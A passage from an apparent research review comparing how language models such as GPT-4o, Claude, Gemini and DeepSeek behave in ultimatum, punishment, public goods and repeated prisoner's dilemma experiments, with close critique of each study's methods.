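A high offer in the ultimatum game may be kind, or it may be meant to avoid rejection. Four of the six models offered more to people than to AIs, by 27 points for DeepSeek, 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and about 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. Gemma offered people 24 points less. The higher offers to people could reflect consideration for them or an expectation that they are quicker to refuse.

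Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much money proposers lost by not making the best offer. They assumed that a person accepts 25% or more and rejects anything lower. For AI responders, they used the model's own average minimum acceptable offer in the same condition. Against a person, the best offer is therefore 25%, which leaves the proposer with 75%. A proposer that offers half keeps 50%, a third less than it could have had. If it offers 20%, the offer is rejected and it gets nothing.

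By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B lost about 96% of the available payoff when it played for itself, because it gave nearly everything away. Gemma lost 100% when it advised one person on what to offer another, because its offers were always too low. GPT-5 mini lost about 92% in the same situation, also by offering too little, but only 8% when it played for itself against another AI. A large loss therefore doesn't show that a model was generous. The estimates also depend heavily on the 25% cutoff. Real people accept some offers below it and reject some above it, so a proposer who offers 24% would not lose everything.

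The models' explanations suggest caution more than kindness. Many treat rejection as the main danger and recommend conceding more to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to make a deal more likely. In the revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk that the other player will refuse. They also suspect that preference training contributes.

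But they warn in the full paper that a model's stated reasons do not reliably reveal how it arrived at an offer. Caution also doesn't explain offers of 90% well, since people accept almost any equal split. And a purely cautious proposer should give much less in the dictator game, yet half of the ten models Polachek and colleagues tested gave at least as much there.

Their experiment adds some newer models to the comparison, but only as proposers. The instructions included the reasoning that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so offering the minimum would earn the most. People who read similar instructions in Andersen's experiment offered 19% on average. GPT-5.1 offered 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37%. Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20%, close to the human average, while DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced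 its percentage as the stakes rose from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The prompts asked every model to respond as if it were human, so the models' default offers may be different. No model played the responder, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made high offers, would reject a low one.

### Predicting rejection without practising it

Models that accept almost any offer may still predict that people would reject unfair ones. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), first released in 2022, reports one of the earliest experiments of this kind. The researchers asked five GPT models to complete short stories about named people playing the ultimatum game, in which the proposer had $10 and could offer any whole number of dollars. A typical story ended with "Ms. Huang decides to", and the model supplied "accept" or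 "reject". The researchers repeated this with 10,000 pairs of names.

The most capable of the five models followed the human pattern closely. Its characters almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. The smaller models' acceptance rates did not vary with the offer. In the most capable model, responses also differed by gender, with male characters accepting $2 from a woman about 60% of the time and female characters accepting $2 from a man about 20% of the time.

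Aher and colleagues asked what a character would do, not what the model itself would accept. Their results still make ignorance of how people respond to low offers an unlikely explanation for low rejection rates in later and more capable models. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in Polachek and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence. It mentioned studies in which people reject low offers out of fairness and said that a responder might feel insulted by 1 or 2 rupees out of 20, but the model's most common offer was 1 rupee.

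*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) put models into a sad or disgusted mood before showing them unfair offers, and most rejected more offers than they did in a neutral mood, as people do. The models may have been reproducing a well-known finding, since the ultimatum game and the effects of emotion on it appear widely in their training text. Either way, a model's rejection rate depends partly on what comes before the offer, so a model that rejects few offers under a neutral prompt can reject more under a different one.

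### Would people mind an AI rejecting offers for them?

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found little sign that people dislike having an AI refuse money on their behalf. If they did, a model that always accepted might just be doing what its users want. In October 2025 they asked a representative sample of Americans, 1,505 after exclusions, how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Some participants rated rejections by a person, and others rated rejections by a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others considered appropriate instead of their private opinion.

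The ratings for people and language models did not differ significantly overall. The largest gap was for an offer of nothing, where participants rated rejection by a language model about 0.11 points less appropriate than rejection by a person, on a scale from −1 to 1. That difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing 11 offers. A sample of this size could miss a slight objection to language models rejecting offers, but is unlikely to miss a strong one.

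People were more critical of language models that decide how to divide money. In a separate experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated eight of eleven dictator-game splits as less appropriate when a language model chose them, including every split that favoured the model's side. Participants in the American sample also thought it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a language model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person the model represents. By that standard, if Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B were acting for someone, their offers of 60% or more would be a worse fault than their insistence on a fair share.

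The participants were outsiders with no money at stake in the model's decision. Someone whose own agent turned down an offer of $20 out of $100 might be less understanding.

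## Do language models pay to punish wrongdoers?

In experiments, most language models usually pay to take points from someone who has behaved badly, often more readily than people do. The clearest exceptions are GPT-4o and o1, which rarely punish when they are the victims but usually do when they are onlookers. When models can reward as well as punish, they mostly reward.

### Victims and onlookers

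Li and Shirado's six games are the most direct test, because the same models both give and punish. The published version adds a fifth model family, Qwen3-30B, to the original four. Each family has one version that answers directly and one that reasons first, marked (R) below. Dictator gifts and minimum acceptable offers are average percentages of the 100 points, and the other columns count trials out of 100.

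| Model | Dictator gift | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods | Minimum acceptable offer | Punished as victim | Punished as onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 | 10 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (R) | 42 | 16 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (R) | 30 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 | 10 | 90 | 95 |
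| DeepSeek-R1 (R) | 28 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 | 20 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (R) | 32 | 96 | 93 | 22 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 | 100 | 64 | 28 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B (R) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 57 | 59 |

Eight of the ten models punished in most trials as victims, and all ten did so as onlookers. The number of trials in which a model punished differed between the two roles by 85 for GPT-4o and 55 for o1, but by no more than 7 for six of the others. The large differences between victim and onlooker are therefore mainly in OpenAI's models.

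Generosity and punishment often go together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in nearly every trial and punished in nearly every trial. But DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, punished every time as an onlooker.

In every family, the reasoning version gave less and punished less as a victim. As onlookers, the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished slightly more than the non-reasoning versions, while the other three reasoning models punished less. Li and Shirado also told GPT-4o to reason in steps before playing the public goods game, and its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. They didn't repeat this in the punishment games, so it is unclear whether reasoning would make GPT-4o punish less.

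The highest figures may partly reflect the order of the options. In all four games with two choices, Option A was the cooperative or punishing one, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not randomise the order. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning chose it in 388. These models may be both generous and strict, or they may favour the first option. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that swapping the order of two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But a preference for Option A cannot explain GPT-4o's results, since it chose that option 98 times as an onlooker and 13 times as a victim.

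### Why accept a 10% offer but punish on someone else's behalf?

GPT-4o would accept an offer of 10 points out of 100, and it rarely punished a partner who had given it nothing, but it almost always paid to punish someone who had taken from a stranger.

GPT-4o is most willing to punish when it gives up the smallest share of its points. Punishing takes 6% of an onlooker's 100 points and 12% of a victim's 50, while rejecting an offer leaves a responder with nothing. The damage done per point given up does not explain why GPT-4o accepts low offers. Victims and onlookers both give up 6 points to remove 30, or five for each point. Rejecting an offer of 10 points deprives the proposer of 90, or nine for each point.

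A dislike of being behind doesn't explain the gap either. Suppose each point of disadvantage costs a player *a* points, as in the formula for the ultimatum game. The victim has 50 points and the partner has 200, so the two options are worth:

do nothing: 50 − 150a
punish: 44 − 126a

The onlooker has 100 points and the taker has 130. Leaving the taker's victim out of the sum, the options are worth:

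do nothing: 100 − 30a
punish: 94 − 6a

In both roles, punishing costs 6 points and narrows the gap by 24, so it is worthwhile only if *a* is above 0.25, which corresponds to a minimum acceptable offer of about 17%. GPT-4o's minimum of 10% implies an *a* of 0.125, so it should not punish in either role. The 0.25 threshold correctly predicts whether a model usually punishes as a victim for seven of the ten models. All ten usually punish as onlookers, but the threshold predicts this for only five. At least some of the onlookers must therefore be punishing for a reason other than their own disadvantage.

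Models may respond differently as victims and as onlookers because the wrongs differ. The victim's partner only failed to give, whereas the onlooker sees someone take points from another player and gain less than that player loses. Many people would consider that worse than keeping one's own money. The wording in Li and Shirado also differs, with the second stage labelled a "Penalty phase" in the victim's instructions but not in the onlooker's.

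Alternatively, alignment training may discourage revenge but not the defence of someone else. This would explain GPT-4o's behaviour well, and of the possible explanations it best supports the claim that alignment training makes models reluctant punishers. But the eight models that usually punished when they were the victims had also been through alignment training, so if such training discourages revenge, it does so only in some companies' models.

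Onlookers might also punish to look trustworthy. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, a 2025 simulation of third-party punishment, agents punished 16 percentage points less often when the decision was private. Li and Shirado left future interaction uncertain, so reputation may have had some effect. Reputation is unlikely to explain an 85-point gap, especially since a victim could want a reputation too.

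Finally, a model may be repeating material from its training data. According to textbooks, a rational responder accepts any positive offer, while in well-known experiments, onlookers pay to punish. GPT-4o could be reproducing the theory in one game and the human result in the other.

Bin Tareaf tested for recall in the ultimatum game by changing the rules so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. Rejecting any lower offer therefore earns more points than accepting it. He gave twelve models whose weights anyone can download a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50. Only one, a small reasoning model, set its cut-off at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned more. Its cut-off looks more like the human habit of refusing less than a third of the total than like a response to the new rules. Qwen3-8B accepted every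 offer, including 10 points.

A similar test for onlookers could make punishing the taker also reduce the payoff of the taker's victim. The model should then stop punishing if its aim was to help the victim, but might continue if it was repeating a familiar result.

An experimenter would need four versions of the game to separate the effect of the model's role from the effect of the type of wrong. The model would be either the victim or an onlooker, and the wrongdoer would either take points or fail to give them. The model should have 100 points whenever it decides, and the options should be in random order. Li and Shirado's games cover only a victim whose partner failed to give and an onlooker who saw someone take. If GPT-4o punished takers both as a victim and as an onlooker, the type of wrong would explain much of the gap. If it punished them only as an onlooker, a reluctance to take revenge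 would be more plausible.

### Withdrawing cooperation instead of paying

GPT-4o does respond to free riders when doing so saves it points. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 runs for each mix of models. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740.

These totals must exclude the points that players received at the start of each round, because a group that never contributed would still have kept 4,000. Full cooperation adds another 4,000. GPT-4o therefore achieved about 98% of the possible gain and o1 less than a fifth.

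In mixed groups, GPT-4o began by contributing about 95% of the time but contributed less as the rounds went on, especially when playing with several o1 players. O1 contributed a little more when it played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset this decline. Groups with two of each model started at 57.5% cooperation and ended below 50%.

In mixed groups, o1 also earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, at least in the early rounds. GPT-4o withdrew cooperation in these games, but it had no option to pay to punish o1, so the results don't show whether it would have done so.

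### Price and the size of the offence

Willingness to punish ought to depend on how bad the offence is and how much punishment costs. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied both in a third-party game, comparing 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults across 796,100 decisions.

One player split 30 points with another, either equally or unequally. The most unequal split was 20 to 10. An onlooker with 10 points could then pay to cut the first player's earnings to zero, at a price that ranged from 0 to 9 points. Each participant in the main experiment made 60 decisions, one for each combination of six splits and ten prices. The model agents were 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each copy had a persona prompt with the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the 1,017 people in the main experiment. Another 142 adults took part in a follow-up.

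All four models punished more often than people did. Liu and colleagues compared them using odds, the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing. The odds were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in 30% of cases, for example, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing in about 84%. The published odds for DeepSeek-V3 don't match the regression result they come from, so how much more often it punished than people is uncertain.

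People punished more as the split became less equal. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and changed little after that. They seem to have followed a rule that any unfairness deserves punishment, even though the punishment takes all 16 points from someone who kept one more than half.

People also punished less as the price rose. The models responded less to price, and GPT-3.5 punished more as it rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the other two but less sensitive than people. The models may be less sensitive partly because points are worth nothing to them, but people responded to price even though each point was worth only 0.01 yuan.

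Asking about feelings probably raised punishment in the main experiment, where participants rated their feelings after seeing each split and again after deciding. In the follow-up, being asked about feelings made people punish more, and it had an even larger effect on every model except o3-mini. On the scale the regressions use, the effect on GPT-3.5 was 4.46 larger than the effect on people. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 punished more than people did by a smaller amount, 3.55. The two numbers come from separate regressions, so they are only roughly comparable, but GPT-3.5 may punish no more than people do when it isn't asked about feelings.

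Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that once a model has written a very negative rating, punishment is the natural way to continue the text. The number of agents can't rule this out, because all 4,068 are the same four models given different personas.

### Punishing the wrong players

Buying punishment is not the same as punishing wrongdoers. In repeated public goods games, models sometimes punish the most generous member of the group.

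Bin Tareaf had four copies of the same model play ten-round games in which each player could pay 1 point to remove 3 from another. For the median model, at least one player bought punishment in 97% of games, but a single purchase was enough for a game to count. Spending was modest, with a median of 2.5 points per player per round. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never bought punishment.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and looked at who was punished. In three of the sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest leaned clearly towards punishing low contributors, and the pattern changed with the wording of the instructions. Players who had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish others in the next round. This suggests little general retaliation, though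 punishment was anonymous, so players couldn't have targeted whoever had punished them.

These models are small by current standards. Even so, frequent punishment is weak evidence of negative reciprocity unless it is directed at those who behaved badly.

### When models can reward instead

Most of these experiments offer a choice between punishing and doing nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also let models reward each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round. Before contributing, each player chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that allowed neither. Members of the first group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

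The human figures below come from the experiment by Özgür Gürerk and two colleagues that inspired the design.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
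| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. GPT-4o used rewards almost exclusively. DeepSeek-V3 used about 20 rewards for every punishment here, although it punished in at least 90% of Li and Shirado's trials in either role.

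The four models without reasoning training became more cooperative over time. O1-mini's contributions fell towards zero, o3-mini at its low and medium settings stayed near 10 tokens, and o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting swung between cooperating and defecting. The averages for those last two are much less certain because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each only once, compared with five times for the others. O3-mini at its medium setting always joined the group with sanctions but still gave only about 11 tokens.

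This is the best support so far for the idea that models would rather reward than punish, but it has a serious gap. The models without reasoning training almost never contributed 5 tokens or less, so they had few obvious offenders to punish. O1-mini contributed that little in 69% of its decisions, but it mostly chose the group where punishment was impossible. The ratio of punishments to rewards therefore reflects both a preference for rewarding and a shortage of offenders to punish.

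Rewards can also cost less than they appear to, because two players who each spend 5 tokens rewarding the other end up where they started, while a player who spends tokens on punishment doesn't get them back. A fairer test would put a scripted free rider in the group with sanctions and see whether the models punished it or only rewarded everyone else.

Models that write their own rules also seem to avoid punishing each other directly. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and proposed rules for their group in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose. They never proposed that a member pay to punish another.

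"Reluctant punisher" is therefore not an accurate general description of language models in experiments that offer punishment as an explicit choice. It does fit GPT-4o when GPT-4o is the victim. O1 is just as reluctant in that role, but it cooperates too rarely to count as a generous reciprocator. Models may still have a broader preference for rewards over punishment, even if they punish readily when punishment is the only response available.

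## Do language models stop cooperating with a partner who cheats?

Most language models quickly stop cooperating with a partner who cheats. Of the 25 models that Affonso tested in repeated games, 20 cooperated less than 10% of the time in the round after a partner defected, and none cooperated more than about a quarter of the time. These results seem to count against the idea that models are reluctant punishers, though a player can stop cooperating without wanting to punish anyone.

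### Withdrawing cooperation pays

Unlike costly punishment, defecting against a defector earns a player a point. It also hurts the partner, who gets 1 point instead of 5 if it defects again.

After a partner cheats, a player might defect to punish the partner, to avoid losing out again, or because defecting always earns more in the current round. A low P(C|D) fits all three motives, so it can't show that a model is vindictive and is much weaker evidence of negative reciprocity than costly punishment is. A high P(C|D) can show that a model is lenient, because the player is giving up points to someone who has just cheated it.

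P(C|C) has a similar weakness. A selfish player may repay cooperation just to keep the partner cooperating.

### Early results on GPT-4 and older models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, first released in 2023, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 started by cooperating, but after its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner went back to cooperating. This looks like a grudge, but GPT-4 also scored more points in each remaining round by defecting.

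GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the third round when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. The payoffs were the same, so point-seeking alone doesn't explain the change. GPT-4 may have treated an accidental defection as less deserving of retaliation, or the mention of mistakes may have prompted it to follow forgiving strategies from the literature.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found more leniency in two of three older models. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated almost every time with an opponent that always cooperated, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with any other.

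Retaliation cannot deter a random opponent, because the opponent's next move doesn't depend on what the player does. Defecting in every round would have earned the most points, so Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 lost points by forgiving. Llama 3 was harsher, but good strategy doesn't fully explain its behavior, because it also passed up the chance to exploit opponents who always cooperated. It behaved much like *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

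Some of Llama 2's leniency came from difficulty with long prompts. Against an opponent that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds. But when the prompt contained the full history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. When Fontana and colleagues showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. They used this shorter history in their main experiments.

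### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso's experiment is much larger, with 51,906 trials across 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, and most of those run for ten rounds. Sixteen models, most of them smaller, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The fixed strategies included always defecting, choosing at random, and *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move.

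The table shows how often 12 of the models cooperated after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected.

| Model | P(C\|C) | P(C\|D) | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
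| GPT-4o mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | Moderate reciprocator |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and less than 10% of the time after its partner defects. A grudge-holder also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. By that definition, GPT-4.1 should be a grudge-holder too. Unconditional defectors rarely cooperate whatever the partner does, and moderate and weak reciprocators fall in between. Llama 3.3 70B is the only anti-reciprocator. It cooperated more after defection than after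 cooperation, which an opponent could exploit.

Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders differ only slightly in how often they cooperate right after a defection. Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 8 of the 179 rounds that followed a defection, and Gemini 3 Pro in about 5 of 181. A rate near zero also isn't necessarily a sign of a grudge, because tit-for-tat has a P(C|D) of exactly zero but forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. P(C|D) covers only the round right after a defection, so detecting a grudge requires checking whether the model keeps defecting after the partner has returned to cooperation.

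These results still count against the broadest version of the claim, that alignment training makes models unwilling to harm a partner in any way. If it did, they should often keep cooperating with cheats. Opus 4.6 repays cooperation very reliably but almost never keeps cooperating with a cheat. The results don't show whether it would give up points to punish one.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found a similar pattern against 240 fixed strategies. Their models moved towards defection against strategies that defected often, and their cooperation quickly fell by about 20% when a cooperative partner switched to defecting. This adds only a little support because the results do not distinguish one model from another.

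### What pooling hides

Affonso pooled the conditional rates over all ten cooperation games, but defection doesn't mean the same thing in each. In one game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than 60% of them turn up. Doing the opposite of what others did last time can be sensible there and has little to do with reciprocity. In the public goods games, a player who contributes less after someone else free-rides also hurts the rest of the group.

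Overall cooperation rates are risky to compare because they depend on the mix of opponents. Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 39.8%. But Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated just before about 72% of its responses, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5. If Haiku 4.5 had kept its conditional rates but faced Opus 4.6's mix of partner moves, the gap after the first round would have shrunk from about 31 percentage points to 17. Haiku 4.5 probably caused some of the difference in partners' behaviour, since strategies like tit-for-tat defect against players who defect. Even so, the conditional rates are a better guide to reciprocity than the overall ones.

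The figures for the nine larger models are also less certain. With one trial per combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate comes from just 56 games, compared with 549 for Gemini 3 Flash. Those 56 games include several hundred rounds, but rounds within a game depend on each other. For example, a single switch to permanent defection in round two may produce eight more defections in later rounds.

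### Cooperating when nothing can follow

The last round is the best test of positive reciprocity in these games, because players know that cooperating can't earn them anything later. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, Opus 4.5 in 56.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% in round nine to 32.2% in round ten, Gemini 3 Pro's from 54.1% to zero, and GPT-4.1's from 47.1% to 1.5%.

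Affonso doesn't separate these last-round choices by what the partner had just done. But if partners cooperated as often in round nine as in the rest of the game, Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round with roughly three quarters of the partners who had just cooperated. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated with none of them. Much of its earlier cooperation may have been a way to get the partner to cooperate in later rounds.

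The last round also affects how grudging Gemini 3 Pro looks. If its partner always cooperated, a model that repaid every cooperative move until round ten and then defected would have a P(C|C) of at most 8/9, or 89%. Some of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 comes from how they play the last round rather than how they respond to cheating.

Affonso interprets the Claude models' behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, and their written reasoning does mention fairness in the last round. He also allows that the models may not think through the consequences of a known ending. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) lean towards the second view. When they told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated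 throughout, which Pal and colleagues call a failure to exploit the opponent. An experimenter could help settle the matter by asking the models which choice would earn more in round ten, because a model that knew the answer and still cooperated would be knowingly giving up a higher payoff.

### Changes between model generations

Models' willingness to repay cooperation, P(C|C), changes a lot between generations, and not always in the same direction. In OpenAI's mini models, it fell from 67.2% in GPT-4o mini to 62.9% in GPT-4.1 mini and 10.5% in GPT-5 mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 12.5% in Gemini 2.0 to 54.0% in Gemini 2.5 and 83.6% in Gemini 3.

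P(C|D), the probability of cooperating after the partner defects, changed much less. It fell from 18.3% to 5.6% and then to 2.8% in the mini models, while in the Flash models it rose from 6.1% to 11.1% and then fell to 0.3%. The newest model in each family is the least forgiving of the three, although one now usually repays cooperation and the other seldom does.

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in OpenAI's cooperation, from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. That comparison overstates the change between generations because Nano is a smaller class of model. Cooperation did not decline steadily among the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%.

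Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8.3% of the time here, where the order of the options was random, but almost always in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where it was not. The games differed in other ways too, but the difference in cooperation strengthens the suspicion that the model favoured the first option in Li and Shirado's game.

Models' scores on Affonso's trust index don't closely track how often they repay cooperation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Nano lowest, which fits their behaviour in the cooperation games. But Llama 3.3 70B repaid cooperation only 14.3% of the time and still scored 0.59, slightly above the average for Claude models.

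### A much more forgiving Claude

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found that a Claude model usually cooperated again right after a partner cheated it. They ran seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the models made almost 32,000 decisions. Each match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The researchers gave the model this probability and the match history, told it to maximise its total score, and asked for a short explanation before each move.

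Six tournaments began with two copies each of ten fixed strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Each tournament had five phases, and players that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. In one tournament, the researchers put a random player back in at each phase. The seventh tournament had four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a random player and a program that tried to work out its opponent's strategy.

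The table covers the newer models in these tournaments and shows how often each cooperated after every possible outcome of the previous round.

| Tournament | Model | Both cooperated | Only partner defected | Only model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly language models, 10% chance of ending | Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
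| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Mostly fixed strategies, 10% | GPT-4o mini | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Same, with a random player put back in | GPT-4o mini | 99.3% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
| Mostly fixed strategies, 25% | GPT-4o mini | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
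| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Mostly fixed strategies, 75% | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 16.7% | No cases | No cases |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After mutual cooperation, the models almost always cooperated again, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash in very short matches. They differed far more in how they responded to cheating. When only its partner had defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 62.6% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.1% of the time against the same set of opponents.

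Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as an unconditional cooperator in the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. The model never defected first, but it seems to have forgiven only one of its partners' six defections (16.7%) and retaliated after the other five. It was therefore generous at the start but fairly strict once a partner had defected.

The models' explanations give some idea of why they forgive. Claude 3 Haiku once cooperated after a defection and explained that this might restore cooperation and earn it more over the rest of the match, which is a selfish reason for leniency. An OpenAI model once misread the history and cooperated straight after a defection, and wrote that both players had "consistently cooperated". Payne and Alloui-Cros found such errors rare, but in the statistics they look the same as forgiveness.

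They also report that OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2% of the time when their explanations considered the opponent's strategy and never when they didn't. They conclude that thinking about the opponent is part of what makes a model retaliate. But the zero rate is based on only about two dozen cases, and a model about to retaliate has an obvious reason to mention what its opponent did.

### Why do the two sets of results differ so much?

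Claude 3 Haiku's 62.6% is far above the 4 to 9% that Affonso found for six later Claude models. Affonso's measure, P(C|D), also includes rounds in which both players defected, not just those in which only the partner did. Measured that way, Claude 3 Haiku's rate would be between 39.7% and 62.6%, so the difference in definition explains less than half of the gap.

Two models appear in both experiments, which helps narrow down the other explanations. Against mostly fixed strategies, with a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini's combined rate must be between 8.9% and 15.5%, compared with 18.3% in Affonso. Gemini 2.5 Flash's must be between 3.4% and 8.3%, compared with 11.1% in Affonso. The experiments used different prompts, and only Affonso's players knew which round would be the last, yet each model's results are less than 10 percentage points apart. The effects of these two design differences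 could partly cancel out, but there is no sign that either has a very large effect on these models.

The prompt is an especially unlikely explanation for Claude 3 Haiku's forgiveness. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their score. When Pal and colleagues added a similar sentence to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 defected almost all the time. If Claude 3 Haiku responds the same way, the instruction should have made it less forgiving.

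Opponents seem to matter more. GPT-4o mini forgave a partner's defection 15.5% of the time when most of its opponents were fixed strategies and 47.3% when most were language models. The prompt did not say who the opponent was, so the model must have been responding to the history of play. The language models cooperated with each other most of the time, and one defection after ten cooperative rounds is easier to forgive than one among many. If the change of opponents had the same proportional effect on Claude 3 Haiku, its 62.6% forgiveness rate would correspond to about 20% against mostly fixed strategies.

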